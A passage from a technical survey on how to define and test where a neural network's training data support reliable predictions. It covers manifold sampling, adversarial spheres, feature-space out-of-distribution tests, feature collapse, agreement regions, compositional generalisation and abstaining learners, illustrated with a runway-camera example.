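Here p is the density along the manifold. With σ = 0.01, moving 0.1 away from the manifold lowers the first term by 50. Moving along the manifold to where the data are ten times as dense raises the second term by only 2.3. As σ shrinks, the drop in the first term grows without limit, while the rise in the second stays the same.

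A model can therefore make large score errors and still place its samples on the manifold. Li and colleagues prove that the samples lie on the manifold whenever the largest score error grows more slowly than 1/σ². The model also recovers the data distribution if the error shrinks to zero. If the error only stays bounded, the samples can follow any smooth distribution on the manifold. In a test on a simple ellipse, a trained network produced a distribution substantially different from that of the data.

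Samples that stay on the manifold limit the excess in an accept set, but the model may sample some regions so rarely that it in effect omits them, which would be a deficit. The formula suggests a membership test, since multiplying the log-density by σ² recovers the distance to the manifold as σ goes to zero. But the theorem concerns the true density, and Li and colleagues leave open how much data it takes to learn the score this well. Chen and Slepčev point out that with a finite training set and low noise, a very accurately fitted score points towards individual training images, so the learned surface is reduced to those images.

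Chen and Slepčev avoid this by learning the projection, a function that moves each nearby input to the closest point on the manifold. Their training objective favours a function that leaves training points where they are, gives the same output all along the line from an input to its projection, keeps its outputs near the data, and moves no input too far. A function that returned only training points would not minimise this objective. The function learns from balls of radius δ around the training points. For a connected manifold, they report a proof that every minimiser yields a surface within about h²/δ of the true one. The h is squared for the same reason that the gap between a circle and a short chord grows with the square of the chord's length. The distance the function moves an input could serve as a membership test, although Chen and Slepčev use the function to generate images.

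The proof requires δ to be a small fraction of the reach, and h to be much smaller than δ. It also covers only exact minimisers, which training may not find. In the experiments with many coordinates, δ was often larger than the reach, and the theory does not yet explain why the method works there. For a circle of reach 1 in 256 dimensions, δ was 16, and the network still recovered the circle to within 0.006 on average.

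### Errors on a support that is known exactly

Constructing the data removes all these difficulties. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to decide which sphere a point is on. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so the support is exactly the two spheres. Measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough to test membership, and the accept set has no deficit or excess.

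Balls around training points would describe the support poorly even here. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is typically only 1.64 from a point on the inner one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere for this reason. Balls large enough to include new points on the outer sphere would also include the empty centre.

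Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more, and found no errors. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point, changing it step by step to increase the network's loss, and moving it back onto its sphere after each step. Every point they tried was therefore in the support and had a known correct label. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

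A simpler network shows how this is possible. It classifies a point as inner when a weighted sum of its squared coordinates (after a rotation) is below 1, and it is right everywhere on both spheres only if all 500 weights are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half the weights were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. At a typical point, all the squared coordinates are small, so the sum depends on the average weight, which was right. The network misclassifies a point that lies entirely along an axis with a bad weight, but random draws almost never produce one. With unlimited fresh training data, the same network learned all 500 weights correctly, so the errors were avoidable.

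Gilmer and colleagues also prove that even a small share of errors must be close to most points. To keep errors as far as possible from a typical point, one would collect them all in a cap at one pole. But in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, whichever pole one chooses. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

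*Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,*

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to standard deviations of a bell curve. With n = 500, an error share of 1% gives about 0.10, and a share of one in ten million still gives only 0.23.

A model can therefore be wrong about an input that lies on the manifold. A better description of the support could not exclude these errors, because they lie inside it. Density can't separate them from the inputs the model gets right either, since it is the same at every point of a sphere.

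Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to real data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for any classifier on a sphere, showing that in high dimensions almost every point is close to any set that is not too small. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites an extension to data spread over a cube, but also a proof that such errors are avoidable when each class is concentrated in a small enough region. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that contains 1% of the images yet is 6.59 away on average. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of the digits did not force them to be that close.

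A low intrinsic dimension also weakens the theorem. If a model misclassifies 1% of a sphere in 26 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error could be about 0.46 instead of 0.10. But this applies only to errors on the surface itself. A tube around a 26-dimensional surface of CIFAR-10 photographs also extends in more than 3,000 other directions, in which the training images vary only by noise.

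## Support as closeness in a network's feature space

Balls around training images work poorly partly because pixel distance can be the same for small and large changes. In the white-dot example, two images are √2 apart whether the dot moves by 2 pixels or by 90. A feature that records the dot's position would put them 2 or 90 apart. The inner layers of a neural network can compute features like this, so engineers can measure distances between features instead of pixels.

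The feature map φ is the function from an input to a network's internal vector for it, usually taken from the layer just before the output. The accept set contains every input whose feature vector lies within r of a training input's:

*S = {x : ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ r for some training input xᵢ}.*

Measuring closeness in feature space is attractive because training discards variation that doesn't help with the task. A network that estimates the aircraft's position has to respond to the centreline but not to the colour of the sky. If it ignores the sky, a runway picture with an unusual sunset has nearly the same features as an ordinary one, so it counts as inside the support even when r is small. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that misclassified images are farther from the training set also held in a hidden layer, which is some evidence that feature distance is related to error. An input can also be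 close to the training features even if it is outside their convex hull, as most test images are.

### Two membership tests

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. They scale every feature vector to length 1, giving z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖. For a new input, they compute the distance from z to each scaled training feature and sort these distances. They accept the input if the k-th smallest is at most a threshold t:

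*r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖ ≤ t.*

Methods that define support by distance in feature space choose a distance threshold t so that 95% of familiar inputs fall within it. Conformal calibration sets t using held-out data, which guarantees that rate for new familiar inputs under the method's assumptions. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) instead sets t from the reference data, by sorting each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The guarantee is lost if the network was trained on those points.

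The number k sets how many training examples a region needs to count as familiar. With k = 1, a single odd training image is enough to create an accepted region. With k = 50, even thirty pictures of night landings aren't enough if they are far from all the other training images. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation, which gave 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet feature vectors, the best k fell to 10.

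Scaling to length 1 matters because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors. Suppose a training image's feature vector has length 10. A familiar image whose vector also has length 10 and points 60 degrees away is at a distance of 10. An unfamiliar image whose vector has length 2 and points 80 degrees away is slightly closer, at 9.9. After scaling, the distances are 1.0 and 1.3, so the familiar image is closer, as it should be. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, removing the scaling raised the share of unfamiliar images that the test accepted from 38% to about 99%.

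The older test comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread of the features around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

*D(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),*

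and the test accepts x if D(x) is below a threshold. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each difference against the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to D in the first and 25 in the second. The result doesn't depend on the features' units, because the means and the covariance change along with them. Nearest-neighbour distances do depend on the units.

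The Mahalanobis test assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that the class probabilities would then have the same form as those a standard classifier's last layer computes. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since other distributions can produce the same form. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class and found that they were not Gaussian.

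Both tests estimate density level sets in feature space. Sun and colleagues prove that their test matches the best possible classifier, given its density estimate, if the features of unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the region where features of familiar inputs are rare. The proof therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs don't have features that are common among familiar ones.

### How well the tests work

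In 2018, Lee and colleagues reported that their Mahalanobis test caught 90.9% of scene photographs with a network trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Much of the gain came from making a small adjustment to each input and using several layers. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, these two additions raised the share of house numbers caught from 54.5% to 96.4%. In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that, with a network trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis test wrongly accepted 87% of unfamiliar images, compared with 55% for the nearest-neighbour test.

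That ranking has since reversed. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also scales the features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and the resulting test consistently beats the nearest-neighbour test on ImageNet with three newer image networks.

The choice of network now seems to matter more than the choice of test. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) used eleven datasets that each cover a narrow domain, such as satellite images or slides of colon tissue. It left a third of the classes out of training, then tested on those classes and on images from entirely different domains. It compared a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the narrow dataset with DINOv2, which had learned without labels from a huge and varied collection of images and was used unchanged. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over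 ten of the datasets.

| Test | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours on ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

With the fine-tuned network, the nearest-neighbour test accepted 27% of handwritten digits as colon tissue. DINOv2's features separated digits from colon tissue perfectly but were worse at separating one kind of tissue from another. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet worsened detection on three of four collections of unfamiliar images.

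The eleventh dataset, of rocks, shows how a few strange training images, such as one of a marble countertop, can widen an accept set. To accept 99% of the training images, including outliers, Yang and colleagues had to set the DINOv2 filter's threshold so high that the two-stage test accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the requirement to 98% cut this to 27.9%. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) moves extreme features towards the centre before measuring distances, which improves several distance-based tests. For a guarantee, however, someone should first check whether the extreme images are mistakes or rare conditions that the accept set should include.

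### Different inputs with the same features

A feature map can send a familiar input and an unfamiliar one to the same vector. No test that uses only the vector can then tell them apart, whatever distance or threshold it uses.

Suppose two numbers summarise each runway picture. x₁ is the aircraft's distance in metres from the brightest stripe on the ground, and x₂ is the fraction of the ground covered by snow. Every training picture is free of snow, and its brightest stripe is the centreline. The network learns to output x₁ as the aircraft's position and ignore x₂, so its feature map is φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

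A picture with complete snow cover, in which the brightest stripe is a snowbank 8 metres to one side of the centreline, has coordinates (2, 1) and feature 2. A training picture with coordinates (2, 0) has the same feature, so the distance between them in feature space is zero, and reducing r doesn't exclude the snowy picture. The accept set contains pictures with any amount of snow for each familiar value of x₁, and the network's estimate for the snowy picture is wrong by 8 metres.

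More generally, let a and b be two inputs with the same features, and let y(a) and y(b) be their correct labels. The network gives both the same output, so

*error at b ≤ error at a + |y(a) − y(b)|.*

In the example, the error at a is zero and the labels differ by 8 metres. The features contain no information about this second term, the difference in labels. If x₂ were the colour of the sky, the labels would be equal and accepting the new picture would be correct. Losing information about a coordinate is therefore dangerous only if that coordinate affects the label of the new picture. The training data don't show which of the two coordinates does, because neither affected the label there.

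When the feature layer is narrower than the input, as when a network maps 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, a continuous mapping always sends some different images to the same feature vector. This matters only if some images that share a vector have different correct labels.

Yang and colleagues argue that training on a single domain makes the loss inevitable. Their theorem divides an input into features that determine its class and independent features that identify its domain. A representation that keeps everything needed for the class and as little else as possible then contains no information about the domain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress this far. The theorem also describes information under the training distribution, so it doesn't establish how a network responds to values absent from training. In the runway example, a network with the feature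 x₁ + x₂ would behave the same on all the training data as one with x₁ alone, because x₂ is always 0, but it would respond to snow. The training data don't favour either network, but weight decay, a common technique that shrinks unused weights during training, favours the one that ignores snow.

### Evidence from real networks

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, constructed images that look different but get identical class scores from a network. They built a reversible classifier, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers from which it can recompute the image exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier uses only these to choose a label. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards.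 The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first.

The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, so poor training doesn't explain this. A search for similar images also succeeded on an ordinary ResNet-152, though the images' scores matched only approximately. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training objective, which encourages a network to use enough information to predict the label but not all the relevant information. On two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction of a network that had made no errors. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, did not have this weakness.

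These experiments matched the images' class scores, but the two membership tests use the layer before the scores, where such images may still differ. The experiments show that an accept set based on class scores has an enormous excess, but because the images were artificial, they don't show how often an aircraft's camera would encounter images in that excess.

In perception research, "metamers" are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent, as *MAME* explains. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses them to show that a network does not ignore the same differences between inputs as a biological system does. An engineer therefore cannot judge by eye which pictures the accept set treats as the same.

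Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to keep their output constant under small input changes were more vulnerable to changes that do alter the correct label. If a few pen strokes turn a 4 into a 9, a network whose output stays constant under every change of that size will give both images the same label.

Natural images of different classes can also have overlapping features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. This task did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. When they tested it on images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis test had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better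 than guessing.

### Forcing the feature map to preserve distances

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this failure feature collapse and proposes to prevent it by constraining the feature map. The constraint, known as the bi-Lipschitz condition, requires constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

*L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖.*

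The left side prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features. The right side keeps the map smooth, so a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the features.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, a method designed to meet this condition. SNGP limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector, and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), also about SNGP, treats this distance as a complement to the more common measure of uncertainty, an input's distance from the boundary between classes.

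The limit on the weights works for residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g changes by at most c times the change in x, with c < 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.1, ten layers give L₁ = 0.35 and L₂ = 2.6, so distances between features stay roughly comparable to distances between inputs. With c = 0.9, the constants are 10⁻¹⁰ and about 600. The condition still holds, but two very different images can have practically the same features.

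In the runway example, any map that satisfies the condition with L₁ = 0.5 puts (2, 0) and (2, 1) at least 0.5 apart, so a test with a small enough r can reject the snow. But if a third coordinate records the colour of the sky on a scale from 0 to 1, the same inequality puts an ordinary sky and a red one at least 0.5 apart. The map can then no longer discard the sky's colour, although discarding it was the reason for using features.

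The inequality also shows that the condition guarantees little by itself. An accept set of radius r in feature space contains all inputs within r/L₂ of a training input and none farther than r/L₁ from all of them. To guarantee accepting everything within a distance s of a training input, engineers must set r = L₂·s. This guarantees rejecting only inputs farther than s·L₂/L₁ from every training input, or 7.4s for the ten layers at c = 0.1. Plain balls of radius s in the input space reject everything beyond s. In the Gaussian example in 1,000 dimensions, plain balls large enough to accept fresh draws also accept the empty centre, and the condition guarantees nothing better. Any improvement has to come from how the network stretches some directions more than others, which the inequality does not specify.

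The condition also can't hold for all images if the feature layer has fewer dimensions than the input. Scaling the features to length 1, which the nearest-neighbour test depends on, violates it too, because all vectors that point in the same direction become identical.

The condition would do what engineers want if it replaced the pixel distance ‖x − x′‖ with a distance that makes snow a large change and a red sky a small one. But someone would first have to decide which differences matter, and the feature map was supposed to determine that.

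### What closeness leaves undecided

Li and colleagues argue more generally that a test on features shows whether an input has unusual features, but the task is to determine whether it comes from a different distribution. They argue that a better score or threshold cannot solve this problem, because training a network only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

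To measure the gap, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real monitor never has both. With the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's error was still over 5% when the unfamiliar images came from classes similar to ImageNet's. They treat this remaining error as irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear test might separate features that a linear one can't. But the experiment shows that much of the information is hard to recover.

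Li and colleagues also found that irrelevant directions in feature space obscure the useful ones. For networks trained on ImageNet, using the unfamiliar images to choose the best directions raised the Mahalanobis test's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them in advance. The covariance matrix Σ, which is central to the Mahalanobis test, did not reliably help either. On a ResNet-50, detection of similar classes improved steadily as they gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which turns the test into plain distance from the class means. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10.

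Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how much detail the model records. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that records the frequency of each breed assigns a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than that of a typical cat. To detect other animals, the model should record only "dog" and "cat". The right level of detail depends on what the user means by unfamiliar, which can't be determined from the data.

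A guarantee depends on whether the error bound holds for an input, not on whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues say that a model should often handle images from a new hospital rather than flag them, and an accept set may include such images if the bound holds for them. Feature tests are still insufficient, because the bound fails exactly when two inputs share their features and differ in their labels.

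*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) largely supports the argument but shows that some apparent failures come from the experiments. One benchmark of scanned documents counted memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them and the tests used them as reference data. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour tests correctly classed the memos as familiar, so their AUROCs were only 0.56 and 0.63. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.92.

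Other cases were hard even without such a mistake. The network's training data included no posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, and every test that used only familiar data had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60 on those posts. A linear classifier reached 0.88, but it was trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar posts. Its inputs were the changes in the network's features when parts of the network were switched off.

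## Support as the region where the data settle the answer

The target, the function that gives the correct label for every input, determines whether snow in a runway picture changes the correct position. Bounding the error on an accept set therefore requires an assumption about the target.

The assumption can take the form of a class F of functions to which the target supposedly belongs, such as all functions whose slope stays below some limit. The training labels rule out every function in F that does not fit them. The agreement region contains the inputs at which all the remaining functions nearly agree:

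*S = {x : |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all f and g in F that fit the training data}.*

Suppose the target and the trained model both belong to F and fit the training data. Then f can be the model and g the target, so the model's error at any x in S is at most ε.

A larger class leaves more functions that fit, so S shrinks. S also depends on the labels, which means that relabelling the same images can change it. Re-encoding the inputs leaves S as it was, provided that the engineer rewrites the functions in F for the new encoding. (A slope of at most 2 per degree Fahrenheit is a different class from a slope of at most 2 per degree Celsius.)

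### From arbitrary functions to straight lines

If F contains all functions, S contains only the training inputs, because a function that fits the labels can take any value at a new input without changing anywhere else.

A limit on the slope changes this. Let F contain the functions that change by at most L·d between two inputs a distance d apart. If f and g both match the label of a training input xᵢ, they are equal there, so

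*|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x)| ≤ 2L·‖x − xᵢ‖.*

With L = 2 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, every input within 0.1/(2·2) = 0.025 of a training input is in S. Balls of radius ε/(2L) around the training points are therefore a special case of the agreement region. Some robot planners use this bound to stay where a learned model is accurate. The number of balls needed to cover the data still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

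S can be larger than the balls. The highest value that a function in F can take at x is the smallest of yᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ over all training inputs, where yᵢ is the label of xᵢ, and the lowest is the largest of yᵢ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖. The input x is in S exactly when these two values differ by at most ε. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1 and L is 2. If their labels are 0 and 2, every function in F that fits them must be a straight line between the two inputs, so every input in between is in S. If both labels are 0, the value at the midpoint could be anything from −1 to 1.

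An affine function is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. If the target is affine and the labels are exact, d + 1 training points that do not all lie in one hyperplane determine the target's value at every input, however far away. This is because any x can be written as a weighted sum of the training points xᵢ, with possibly negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and an affine function satisfies f(x) = Σ wᵢ·f(xᵢ).

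The white dot on a row of 100 pixels shows how much the assumed class of functions matters. Images with the dot at opposite ends are √2 apart and their positions differ by 99 pixels, so any slope limit that the target meets is at least 70. With a tolerance of 1 pixel, each ball covers shifts of at most about 0.005 pixels, and covering the row takes at least about 10,000 images. But the dot's position is also an affine function of the pixels, because it equals the sum of each pixel's brightness times its place in the row. An engineer who assumes an affine target needs only 100 images, one for each pixel.

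This requires exact labels. If each label can be off by up to η, two affine functions that fit the labels to within η differ by at most 2η at the training points, and by at most 2η·Σ|wᵢ| at x. With training points at 0 and 1, the input 100 has weights −99 and 100, so the disagreement there can be 199 times as large. *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) proves a similar bound for functions built from a known list of basis functions, where the error outside the training region is at most a condition number times the error inside it.

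The convex hull is the region in which an affine fit does not amplify label errors. Inside it, all the weights can be non-negative, so the factor Σ|wᵢ| is 1, and outside it the factor exceeds 1. The amplification outside the hull can still be small. Hayakawa and colleagues' bounds imply that with a million training points, the factor for a typical new draw from a 100-dimensional Gaussian is very probably no more than about 3.

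Many other classes lie between these. *Engression* (2023) points out that two monotone functions of one input can agree across the training range and still differ by any amount beyond it.

A model can also be right at inputs outside S. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. When such a network is trained on a linear target, it converges to that target if there are enough data and they cover every direction from the origin. Other ReLU networks fit the same data but bend away from the target beyond them, so the straight continuation comes from the training procedure.

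### New combinations of familiar parts

Suppose a model predicts an aircraft's stopping distance from its touchdown speed (slow or fast) and the runway surface (dry or wet). The training data contain three of the four combinations: 200 metres for slow and dry, 300 for fast and dry, and 400 for slow and wet. If the target is the sum of a function of speed and a function of surface, the distance for fast and wet must be 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 metres. Fast landings on wet runways are then in S, even though the training data contain none.

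Training data can include every value of each input without settling the prediction for every combination. If an additive model is trained only on slow landings on dry runways and fast landings on wet ones, adding a number to its slow term and subtracting the same number from its dry term leaves the fit unchanged but changes the prediction for slow landings on wet runways.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, give exact conditions. They compare two functions by their mean squared difference, and define τ as the largest factor by which this difference can grow from the training distribution P to the deployment distribution Q:

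*τ = largest value of E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²] over f and g in F.*

For sums of two functions of discrete inputs, they prove that τ is finite under two conditions. Every value of each input that occurs in deployment must also occur in training, and the table of training probabilities must not split into separate blocks under any reordering of its rows and columns. If the three training combinations are equally common and all four are equally common in deployment, their bound gives τ ≤ 6, while the exact value is 3.

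For continuous inputs, they prove a bound for sums f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are groups of coordinates and f₁ and f₂ are arbitrary functions. The bound requires Gaussian inputs, the same distribution for each group in training and deployment, and a training covariance matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is positive. A second version allows a separate function for every coordinate. It requires each pair of coordinates to be jointly Gaussian, the covariance matrix to be non-degenerate, and each coordinate to have the same distribution in training and deployment. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 in training, τ is at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

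These bounds apply to the average error over deployment inputs, so they do not guarantee a small error at each one. The restriction to sums is also essential. Dong and Ma prove that if deployment inputs can fall outside the topological support of the training distribution, and a mild technical condition holds, some pairs of two-layer networks agree perfectly on the training distribution but differ greatly in deployment.

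Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend the idea to images made of separate objects. Their model is

*f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),*

where zₖ describes one object, φₖ draws it, and C combines the drawings, for example by placing one in front of another. They assume that the engineer knows C and the description of every object in the training images. A model that matches the target exactly on the training distribution then matches it on all combinations, provided that:

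- the functions are smooth enough and agree at one starting point;
- each object's descriptions cover the same range in training as in deployment;
- for every description of an object, the other objects vary enough in training to reveal all of it.

The last condition matters when objects overlap. If a foreground shape always hides the same part of the shape behind it, no training image shows what that part looks like.

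An experiment tested this on images of two coloured shapes. The compositional model had a separate network for each shape and a fixed rule for overlaying the shapes, while the monolithic model was a single network of similar size. The table gives R² over all combinations. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average image.

| Training images | Model | R² on all combinations |
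|---|---|---|
| Mostly one shape varies at a time | Monolithic | −0.50 |
| Mostly one shape varies at a time | Compositional | 0.95 |
| The same, but some positions never occur | Compositional | 0.90 |
| Both vary, but remain roughly alike | Compositional | 0.95 |
| Both vary, but remain almost identical | Compositional | 0.59 |

The monolithic model had an R² of 0.95 on new images of the kind it was trained on, so ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. When some positions were missing, the compositional model failed at exactly those positions. A version with transparent shapes violated the conditions and still reached 0.98, so the conditions are stricter than necessary.

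Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, claims a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization. The model's computation has to follow the structure of the task, and each internal component has to encode everything it needs from the training data and nothing redundant. Li verified the proof with Lean 4, a proof-checking program, but this cannot establish that a real task has the assumed structure.

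Other classes allow the parts to interact. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* covers labels that are inner products of two vectors, one computed from each part of the input, and *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends additive models to include interactions. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu et al., 2023) rewrites some inputs outside the training range as new combinations of a training input and a difference between training inputs. If training covers 0 to 1, the input 1.5 is the training input 0.9 plus 0.6, which is also the difference between some pairs of training inputs.

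### Learners that abstain

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a classifier that answers only where all the functions in F that fit the data agree, and abstains elsewhere. If F contains the target, every answer it gives is correct, whatever distribution the new input comes from. The open question is how often it abstains on ordinary inputs.

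For a finite class, a short argument gives an upper limit. The functions that still fit after training determine the region where the classifier abstains, so a class of |F| functions allows at most 2^|F| such regions. The region never contains a training input, because all the remaining functions agree there. A fixed region with probability q escapes all n training inputs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Adding this up over all possible regions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier abstains on at most a share

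*(|F|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n*

of new inputs from the training distribution. With 10 functions, 1,000 training inputs and δ = 1%, that is about 1.2%. With 10,000 functions, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

With an infinite class, the classifier can abstain much more often. Suppose F is the class of halfspaces, each of which labels the inputs it contains as positive, and all the training labels are positive. The halfspaces that fit are those that contain the whole training set. The inputs they all contain form its convex hull, which is therefore the agreement region. For Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, the classifier would abstain on practically every new input, even though a few thousand examples are enough to learn a halfspace with good average accuracy.

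Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by tolerating a few errors. Their learner receives labelled training inputs and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution or from an adversary. It fits a classifier h, then searches F for a function that agrees with h on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs still accepted. If it finds one, it rejects the test inputs on which the two differ. It repeats the search until no such function remains, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

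If F contains the target, two error rates shrink roughly like √(d/n): the share of fresh training-distribution inputs that the learner rejects, and the share of test inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. Here d is the VC dimension of F and n is the number of inputs in each set. For halfplanes, d is 3, so 30,000 inputs give a bound of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with a million weights usually has a VC dimension in the millions, which makes the bound useless. The learner also needs a batch of test inputs, which is awkward on a runway because the monitor has to accept or reject each image before the next one arrives.

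Searching for a disagreeing function can be very slow even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain efficient algorithms by letting the learner reject the whole batch of test inputs. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. The learner must also accept, with high probability, when the test and training inputs have the same distribution. For halfspaces and Gaussian training inputs, their test compares averages of products of coordinates and estimates how many test inputs fall where the remaining halfspaces disagree.

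A learner of this kind could meet its definition and still reject every batch that differs slightly from the training data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that accept moderate shifts for classes such as decision trees and intersections of halfspaces. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithms of this kind for neural networks. Its algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units runs in polynomial time if the training distribution is bounded and satisfies a further condition on its tails, but the networks used for camera images have many more layers.

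### Whether training can reveal a difference

Without test inputs to compare, the data can settle the answer only if the training distribution produces inputs on which the candidate functions differ. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this for yes-or-no labels on a countably infinite set of possible inputs.

If the class is finite and every possible input has positive probability in training, some sample size is large enough to learn every target in the class, whatever distribution the test inputs come from. But for any class of at least three functions, and any test distribution that gives every input positive probability, there is a training distribution that can produce infinitely many different inputs and on which every learner fails. For some target in the class, the learner's error stays above a fixed level at least half the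 time, however large the sample.

With only two possible labels, at least two of any three functions agree at each input, so some pair agrees at infinitely many inputs. If training draws only from those inputs, the data are the same whichever of the two functions is the target, so no learner can be right about both.

The noisy runway camera meets the positive theorem's condition, but settling the answer may still take a very large sample, because the sample size needed depends on how often training inputs separate the candidate functions. If two functions differ only on snow-covered runways and one flight in a million meets snow, it takes about 700,000 flights to have an even chance of seeing a snow-covered runway.

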